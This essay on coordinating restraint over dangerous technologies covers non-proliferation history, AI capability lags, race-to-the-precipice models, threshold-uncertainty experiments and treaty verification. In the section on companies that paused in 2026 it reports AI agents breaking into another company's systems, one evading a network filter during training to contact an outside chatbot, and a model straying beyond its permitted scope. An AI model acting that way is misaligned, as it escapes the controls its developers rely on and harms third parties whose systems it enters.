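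Several countries could have built a bomb quickly but had little wish to, while Egypt wanted one and could not make it. Cost was not the main obstacle for a rich country. In 1963 American analysts thought a programme making two simple bombs a year would cost at most 180 million dollars, which the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) puts at a little under a billion in 2005 dollars.

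The intelligence agencies were less alarmed than the president. Their June 1963 estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, considered eight candidates: China, Israel and India, which all eventually built nuclear weapons, and Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. The agencies concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years, though they expected Israel to try to build one "unless deterred by outside pressure" (Wilson Center, *National Intelligence Estimate NIE 4-63*, 1963).

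Analysts who returned to the question in 1985 thought the spread was slow mainly because governments had weaker incentives to build a bomb than people had once believed. Lavoy also credits American policy, which made non-proliferation a priority soon after these warnings, so Kennedy's forecast may have helped prevent the spread it described. It is hard to say how much the 1968 treaty added, because West Germany and Japan had American protection and the Soviet Union did not let its Eastern European allies build bombs.

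The forecasters also missed Pakistan and North Korea, which appear in neither McNamara's table nor the list of eight. According to a 1966 estimate, Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were likely to want a bomb, but all three would need substantial outside help. South Africa built six bombs, largely on its own, before it ended the programme in 1989 and dismantled them. Many capable states can evidently hold back for decades, which is encouraging for a small agreement. But an agreement limited to the states listed as capable in 1963 would have left out two of today's nuclear powers.

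### How the non-proliferation system works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognises the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

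The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs a system of checks called safeguards to verify that treaty members without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Each government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check these records against their own counts and measurements, and leave seals and cameras to help detect movement of material between visits. For the treaty's first two decades, they looked mainly at declared sites. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it.

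The countries that sell nuclear equipment also made their own rules to make it harder for states to break a promise not to build nuclear weapons. In 1974 a group of them, the Zangger Committee, published a list of items that its members would export only if the buyer accepted safeguards on their use. That year India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened the conditions of sale. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to supply a state outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The group now has 48 members.

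The suppliers' rules limited how many states could build a bomb quickly, and the treaty gave states that could build one a reason not to. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is perhaps the best precedent for control by a few states, since seven governments could make a bomb harder to build almost everywhere. But its guidelines are not legally binding on members, and in 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty. It did so largely because the United States wanted the exception.

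### How four states came to be outside

India began working secretly on nuclear explosives well before the treaty, and by 1966 had been doing so for over a decade, according to Lavoy. China's test in 1964 strengthened the case for finishing the work. American analysts expected Pakistan to follow, probably with Chinese help, if India went ahead. Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972, soon after losing a war with India. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, brought home stolen designs for uranium centrifuges, and his agents bought many of the parts from European firms. India tested weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan did the same later that month. China's decision to build the bomb therefore made India's more likely, and India's made Pakistan's more likely.

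Israel built a reactor at Dimona with French help from the late 1950s, before the main nuclear suppliers had common rules. By 1966 American analysts believed Israel had stockpiled enough uranium outside safeguards for a few weapons. Egypt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, hoping that Israel would too, but Israel has never signed it.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors took samples in 1992, they found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and SIPRI estimates that it may now have around 60 warheads.

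Iran could be the next to leave. In September 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, its parliament received a bill to withdraw from the treaty. The head of the IAEA said that inspectors had carried out no checks inside Iran for more than six months, according to Infobae's *El régimen de Irán acelera un proyecto en el Parlamento para abandonar* (2026). They could no longer account for its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapons grade. In November a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had not decided to leave and would keep its obligations while it was a member, according to a Russian news report, Профиль's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*.

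Other states may be becoming less content to go without nuclear weapons. SIPRI sees hints that several non-nuclear governments in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East want nuclear weapons to play a larger part in their defence, though this can mean relying on an ally's weapons. In May 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. The number of nuclear powers has been stable for 20 years, but each state's chance of defecting may well have risen.

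### How quickly others catch up in AI

A state can acquire a dangerous AI capability by training its own model or by downloading one. Training is harder, but the cost of reaching a given level of capability can fall very fast.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the American company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or one eighty-sixth as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of overall ability. At the speed assumed earlier for H100 chips, a company would need about 86,000 of them to complete the larger run in a little over four months, but only 1,000 to complete the smaller one in the same time. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost roughly 2.7 billion dollars for the larger run and 31 million for the smaller, excluding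 staff, electricity and failed experiments.

This is probably an extreme case, and Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative. A better-documented comparison is between the American model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the version of DeepSeek-R1 released three months later. They also have nearly equal scores, and the Chinese model took about an eighth of the computation. Later developers can learn from the leaders' published methods, and sometimes from their models' answers, so neither comparison shows how little computation a developer would have needed to reach those scores first.

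Several groups have estimated how far other developers trail the leaders. Many of the figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists Epoch's findings about models whose weights anyone can download. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes figures from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

| Who made the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
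| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models with the best models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The same, for cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
| AI Security Institute | The same, for cyber abilities | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
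| Amodei, September 2026 | Chinese models with American ones | Rarely more than 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that run on a home computer's graphics card with the best models | A year or less |

Researchers at Stanford University think China has come closer than this. Business Today (2026) quotes their 2026 report as saying that the American lead in performance "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. This may still be compatible with a lag of several months, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up. But Stanford and Epoch AI are evidently using different measures, since the Stanford report also says that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American.

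The true lags may be longer than most of these estimates. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, so an estimate of four months would become nearly eight. Its data are imperfect, but public tests could plausibly understate the lag, since developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

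### How long the number could stay small

Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the lag of open models is largely China's lag. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover most of the developers closest to the frontier. The next country is further behind, by a couple of years according to Scher and colleagues' estimate, so *n* is still close to two for the most capable systems.

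How long it would stay there depends partly on how fast the computation needed for a given ability decreases. If it falls to a third of its previous level each year, a run that needs 86,000 chips today would need about 1,100 after four years. If it falls to a tenth each year, the run would need 860 after two years. At that scale, many companies and some universities could afford the run, and the chips would be much easier to hide.

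A pause would probably slow this down, because the lags in the table measure how long it takes to match something that already exists. If the leaders stopped, their followers would have nothing new to copy. Even so, it seems safer for the members of a small agreement to plan on a few years than on decades.

That time can disappear at once if a developer releases a model's weights, because any state with modest hardware can then use the model without training anything. Two countries may be able to train the most capable AI while nearly all countries can use AI as good as last year's best. The smaller number matters most for superintelligence, where the main worry is the first builder, but last year's abilities may be enough for cyberattacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks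 for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) comes closer to the view that participation must be universal. It argues that if cheap open models stay close behind expensive ones, regulators may need many actors to comply or may have to enforce the rules through hardware. Hardware enforcement would require new technology and considerable political will. Whether the gap shrinks or widens depends on how extra computation translates into ability, which researchers have not settled.

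A lag between releases is also not the same as the delay a restriction causes. A sophisticated group may find an adequate substitute through another channel, such as theft, well before an equivalent open model appears. A less skilled group may take longer to use a model it already has. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore argues that anyone who claims a restriction causes delay should say which groups it would delay and what else they could use. So for a small agreement, controls on publication and theft matter as well as limits on training.

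### Why small teams matter more in biology

As far as anyone knows, no group other than a state has ever had a nuclear weapon. The materials come from large, expensive plants, so a treaty can concentrate on governments. Biology has no such bottleneck, since many people learn its methods for good medical reasons and ordinary laboratories are common. A contagious disease also spreads without further effort by whoever released it. For biological risks, the *n* in the formula therefore has to count teams and individuals as well as states.

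Even tiny probabilities add up over so many people. If a million people had the necessary skill and access, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 63 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and an attempt could fail.

A government has strong reasons not to start an epidemic, since the disease could reach its own people and other states might retaliate. Some individuals do not care about these risks, and threats are unlikely to deter the few people who want to destroy civilisation, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual". The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on a large scale. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, and it turned to nerve gas, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Such groups have been rare and not very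 competent, so the danger depends largely on how easy the science becomes.

Governments still matter, because they have run the largest biological weapons programmes and because only they can supervise the laboratories on their territory. But an agreement among two or six of them would leave out most of the world's laboratories. Governments can also reduce *n* by limiting who may work with the most dangerous agents. If 100,000 people had access in the example above instead of a million, the yearly chance of an attempt would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

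## Whether states race from ambition or from fear

How likely a capable state is to defect depends partly on its motive. It may build a dangerous technology because it wants to be the only state that has it, or because it fears being the only one without it. A state in the prisoner's dilemma has both motives, whereas a state in the assurance game has only the fear.

A state racing from ambition will hold back only if it expects a penalty larger than its gain, while a state racing from fear mainly needs good evidence that the others are holding back. One test of motive is whether a state would still build the technology if it were certain that its rivals would not.

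### How much trust restraint needs

In the assurance game, a state needs to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. This is because it loses 2 if it makes the mistake of holding back while the rival builds, but only 1 if it makes the mistake of building while the rival holds back.

Governments can change the required trust by changing either cost:

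| Situation | Cost of holding back alone | Cost of building needlessly | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assurance game | 2 | 1 | 67 per cent |
| Defences raise the payoff of holding back alone from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| A penalty cuts the payoff of building alone from 3 to 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 per cent |
| A bigger prize raises the payoff of building alone from 3 to 3.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 95 per cent |

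Penalties therefore help even when no state is ambitious. A state that sincerely wants restraint can still be very hard to reassure if it would gain almost as much from building alone as from mutual restraint.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of a technology race is about how careful the competitors will be once they have started. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

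A team with a skill of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3. A less skilled team, at 0.6, can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.2, which gives a score of 0.4. The world then faces an 80 per cent chance of disaster instead of 50 per cent.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. If enmity is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

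Suppose nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, and this is worth more to it the greater its enmity. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if it does win. With *n* teams, an enmity of *e*, and skill spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, the two effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at 1 if that is lower. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* equal to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

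| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any skill level | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |

Enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Extra teams usually do too, but they can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because a low-skilled team that gambles is then less likely to win. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an added reason to gamble.

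Knowledge of rivals can lower or raise the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. But if the enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2, so that skill counts for more, it raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent.

The model does not show whether states race from ambition or from fear, because enmity in the model covers both the wish to win and the fear of losing. It also does not let teams stop racing, so it is better evidence of how a race becomes dangerous than of whether states could avoid one.

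### Adding luck to the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. The model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. A higher score makes a state more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness determines how much more likely. A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52 per cent chance of beating its rival if decisiveness is 1, and an 88 per cent chance if decisiveness is 20.

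States cut fewer corners when luck matters more, because they gain less by cutting them. Luck also changes how information affects safety. Knowing one another's abilities makes states safer when decisiveness is low and luck matters more, because a weak state sees that it is far behind and stops gambling. This knowledge makes states less safe when decisiveness and enmity are both high, because two states that find they are level both cut corners. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the effect switches from helpful to harmful at a decisiveness of about 6.

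This makes exaggeration itself dangerous. If governments believe that a little more speed will certainly win the race, they will take more risks, even if the technology is decades away or depends mostly on luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the loser can cause a disaster, for instance through its own tests. Each state then invests less in safety, since its rival receives part of the benefit. If autocracies care less about casualties, a democracy racing against one will be less careful than it would be against another democracy.

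### Models in which states can stop

Several recent models include the option to pause, but they reach different conclusions about whether rational states would take it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, because it is so dangerous that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so more capability always helps. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that would destroy both states, because the paper treats defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control as a later one. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which harms each model includes.

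Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make this cost a number that can vary. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state moves faster but has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a pausing state has none. The cost of a catastrophe is measured against the value of winning safely, so a cost of 2 means that it is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these ranges:

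| Assumptions | Cost at which both race whatever the other does | Cost at which they pause only if they trust each other | Cost at which both pause whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck | Below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck | Below 0.8 | 0.8–2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, little luck | Below 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | Above 5.9 |

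The same race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for governments that think a catastrophe is unlikely to be very bad, and an assurance game for governments that take it more seriously. If one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that it pauses while the other state races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues may somewhat overstate the benefits of pausing, because their model assumes that a pause removes all risk and that one of the two states still wins safely in the end. A real pause might last decades and never produce safe superintelligence. Two of the paper's authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence. But the ranges follow from the model's assumptions, and a reader who disagrees with the 15 per cent figure can change it.

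*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. It describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy a technology even though they expect to lose by it on average. The first to deploy gets almost the entire prize, so waiting has little value. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, perhaps partly because competitors that would deploy anyway become more likely to expect a loss. They still don't stop, because a state that is convinced its rival will go ahead expects to share the catastrophe whatever it does, and can only compete for the prize.

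Both sides may be describing possible outcomes of the same game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. When AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is stable and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Gan likewise finds that two powers can each gain from a mutual pause and still end up racing.

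Suppose racing makes each firm's profits grow by 20 per cent a year, while moving at the pace of safety research makes them grow by 8 per cent. Counting only profits, both firms are better off at the safer pace if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 12 per cent a year, the difference between the two growth rates. A state that cared about its citizens' lives should slow down at a much lower risk. However, the safer pace is harder to maintain if firms can hide new abilities before releasing them, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

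### Experiments with a shared catastrophe

These models assume that the players know what would trigger a catastrophe, and experiments suggest that this assumption matters a great deal. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that people cooperated about as well when they did not know how bad a catastrophe would be as when they did, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know what would trigger it.

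*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested how much uncertainty people could tolerate. The experiment put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student had 11 euros to spend and another 20 that could not be spent during the game. They could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at 1 euro each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought fewer chips than a certain threshold, every member lost 15 euros. Before buying, the students announced what they intended to buy, but these announcements were not binding.

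Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range, within which every value was equally likely.

| Threshold | Results for ten groups | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided the catastrophe | 98 per cent |
| 145–155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30 per cent chance | 80 per cent |
| 140–160 | None avoided it | 55 per cent |
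| 135–165 | None avoided it | 46 per cent |
| 100–200 | Nine had no chance of avoiding it, and one had a 7 per cent chance | 18 per cent |

Theory predicted the sudden change between the second and third rows. A student who bought one fewer expensive chip saved 95 cents, the price minus the 5 cents the chip would have earned. If the group was otherwise sure to avoid the catastrophe and the range was 10 chips wide, this raised the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which cost the student 1.50 euros on average. With a range of 20 chips, the average cost was only 75 cents, so the student gained by leaving the purchase to somebody else. This becomes profitable once the range exceeds about 16 chips.

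Everyone would still have gained by cooperating, even with the widest range of possible thresholds. If a group had bought all 200 chips, each member would have ended up with 30 euros, compared with 16 if nobody had bought any. The catastrophe was equally bad in every version and the students had the same preferences, so uncertainty about the threshold was enough to turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

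*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes a similar experiment in which every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups did especially badly when they did not even know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better when their members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the cost fairly.

### Why disagreement about AI risk matters

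AI is closest to this last case. Nobody knows what level of ability would make an AI system uncontrollable, and experts do not agree on the odds. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys covering more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. These surveys do not identify the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous.

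The experiments suggest that governments can cooperate without agreeing on whether a disaster would kill millions or everybody, but that they would find it much harder without agreeing on which systems are too dangerous to build. Without that agreement, a government can always tell itself that one more model will probably be safe, much as a student in the experiments could hold back one more chip. Tests that show where dangerous abilities begin might therefore do more for an agreement than stronger warnings about the consequences.

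The comparison with states is imperfect. The students played for small sums and could make up for one another's failures by buying more chips, whereas one state's caution cannot undo another's dangerous AI system. This difference probably makes the real problem harder. But states, unlike the students, can punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, fear of the catastrophe will not sustain an agreement, and members need penalties such as trade restrictions. So even states that all fear the same disaster may need a treaty with the kind of penalties designed to restrain ambitious states.

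### The German bomb

The United States began the Manhattan Project, its effort to build an atomic bomb, largely out of fear. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. In 1942 the German army gave up hope of having a bomb in time for the war, and the German programme stayed small. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

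The Manhattan Project also fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. Secrecy and spending grew, and by 1944 the project took 0.4 per cent of American output.

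Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. If fear of Germany had been the only motive for the American bomb project, it should have slowed down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because Germany was not close to a bomb, but hardly anyone else did. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.

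By then the American government had other reasons to finish the bomb. It wanted to end the war with Japan, it had spent about two billion dollars, and some officials were already thinking of the Soviet Union. A race that starts from fear can evidently continue after the fear has gone. Better intelligence might have had more effect in 1942 than it did in 1944, though no American government could have relied on a promise from Hitler.

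### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 election campaign. By 1961 American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was not ahead. The United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

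Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev hoped that the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give up. Because he offered no proof, the Americans could only guess, and they built missiles to be safe. On this account, the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

Fear plausibly explains the American missile build-up before 1961, but the Americans went on building after they learned they were ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. They continued partly because orders had already been placed and Congress and the Air Force were pressing them to, and partly because few in Washington wanted to give up the advantage. The Soviet Union then had good reason to be afraid, and spent the rest of the decade catching up.

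In both cases, good information came too late to stop a programme that already had money and supporters. Information would probably help an agreement more if states had it before they committed to a programme.

### Companies that paused in 2026

AI companies have faced a similar choice. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors were doing. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

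A fearful player in an assurance game should behave this way, since it holds back only when it would not lose too much by doing so. An ambitious company could adopt the same rule and use its competitors as an excuse, so the policy alone doesn't show which motive a company has.

OpenAI's behaviour that summer is more informative. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not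 reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

OpenAI did all this without a promise from Anthropic, Google or any Chinese company to do the same. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, it would have kept going. Its managers seem to have thought, at least for a while, that continuing was dangerous even to OpenAI.

But a company gives up much less by pausing for a few weeks than for several years, and OpenAI released another powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, between the two incidents. It also paused only after its systems had misbehaved. Some of the risks it was avoiding, such as lawsuits and investigations, fall on the company alone, and concern about these would not make anyone hold back from a danger shared by the whole world.

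According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several American AI companies supported Amodei's call in September to pace the frontier, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. One would expect such statements from people in a race they dislike. But the statements are also easy to make, since a company that supports a general slowdown gives up nothing until the slowdown happens.

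### Whether there is a race at all

Some critics think this debate takes the race too much for granted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, called his 2026 chapter on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race *The most dangerous fiction*. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a race needs a definite goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race for national income. The case for hurrying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) assumes that another country is doing the same, or soon will, and that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If China is not planning to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to do so, and if the advantage would be modest, there is much less reason to fear losing.

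The critics can point to China's own plans. The "AI Plus" policy that its government published in August 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, but no date for superintelligence. A country can compete hard to sell and use AI without trying to dominate the world with it.

Some papers argue that talk of a race has consequences even if the race is imaginary. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican congressman who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and argues that politicians who see AI as a contest for national survival remove any rule that might slow its development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

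The trust threshold shows how a fictional race could become real. Suppose each government would hold back if it were more than 67 per cent sure that the other would too, and each is 70 per cent sure. Then speeches about a race reduce one government's confidence to 60 per cent, and it starts to build. The other government sees this, and its confidence falls much further. Both now race, and each can cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

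Defenders of the race narrative reply that Chinese companies have announced the goal that the critics doubt. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Most estimates also put Chinese models only months behind American ones. A government that waited for proof of Beijing's intentions might learn of them too late, because the technology would be much the same whether China meant it for factories or for conquest.

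*Mutually Assured Deregulation* concedes that China's internal debates are hidden, so scholars have to infer its aims from public statements and changes in its rules. Critics therefore cannot show that China is not racing, but officials have no better grounds for saying that it certainly is. The critics are probably right that American politicians have claimed more than they know. They are less convincing when they treat competition between companies as a fiction, because the companies are plainly trying to overtake one another.

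A government unsure whether its rival is driven by ambition or fear could test this by proposing a limit that applies equally to both sides, starts at the same time and allows each to check the other. A fearful rival should want to accept, while an ambitious one would have to refuse or plan to cheat. Neither plan put forward in 1946 was a fair test, because each would have left one side exposed.

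## Whether cheating can be found and answered in time

An equal limit on both sides reassures neither unless each can check in time that the other is keeping it. A breakout, meaning a rapid or secret advance towards the forbidden technology, becomes decisive when the other members can no longer undo its effects. Before then, they have to find it, confirm that it is a violation, and respond. If a breakout takes 12 months to become decisive and the others need three months to respond, their inspectors have nine months to find it, but only one month if the breakout takes four.

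### What a would-be cheat compares

A government considering cheating can weigh the gain from success against the chance and consequences of discovery. Suppose, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, that it gets 4 if everyone keeps the agreement, 5 if it builds alone, and 2 if the others find out in time and build too. Cheating then gives a better result on average unless the chance of discovery is at least one in three. If building alone brought lasting dominance worth 20 instead of 5, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 89 per cent to remove the advantage of cheating.

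The chance of finding a secret programme depends on how long the inspectors have. If they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it each month, they have a 46 per cent chance over a year but only 26 per cent over six months. In the first example, the same inspectors would deter cheating that took a year but not cheating that took six months.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a treaty limiting a state to 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none. A ban on superintelligence is a limit of zero, so even a small hidden project would matter. Coe and Vaynman also expect skilled states to need closer monitoring, because their secret programmes would succeed sooner.

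### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In April 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no provision for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

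According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union began a massive expansion of its programme just as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of secret laboratories that the government disguised as a commercial organisation. Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, describes more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan in his memoir *Biohazard*. Chas (2022) recounts that the Soviet military also developed virulent strains of smallpox and mass-produced the virus. In the same years, the WHO was eradicating the disease, partly with vaccine that the Soviet Union had donated.

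Outsiders got one strong hint of Soviet cheating in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this, but they had no right to inspect the site, and the dispute lasted until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in the 1990s.

Two defectors exposed the programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Guardian's obituary of Pasechnik (2001) reports that President Bush and British prime ministers Margaret Thatcher and John Major challenged Mikhail Gorbachev about the violations. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later wrote *Biohazard*,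 defected in 1992 and supplied more details. An agreement that year between Russia, Britain and the United States provided for visits to suspicious sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories.

The other members therefore learned the scale of the cheating 17 years after the signing. If the weapons had been decisive, this would have been far too late. Alibekov said he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he toured its former weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections might have reassured people like him much earlier, though they might not have changed the minds of the men who ordered the programme.

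### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, has its own inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Members declare their chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. The inspectors checked the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which ended in July 2023 when the United States became the last country to finish. They also visit more than 200 industrial plants in an ordinary year.

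A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. But no member used this right in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another country is awkward and a search that finds nothing is embarrassing.

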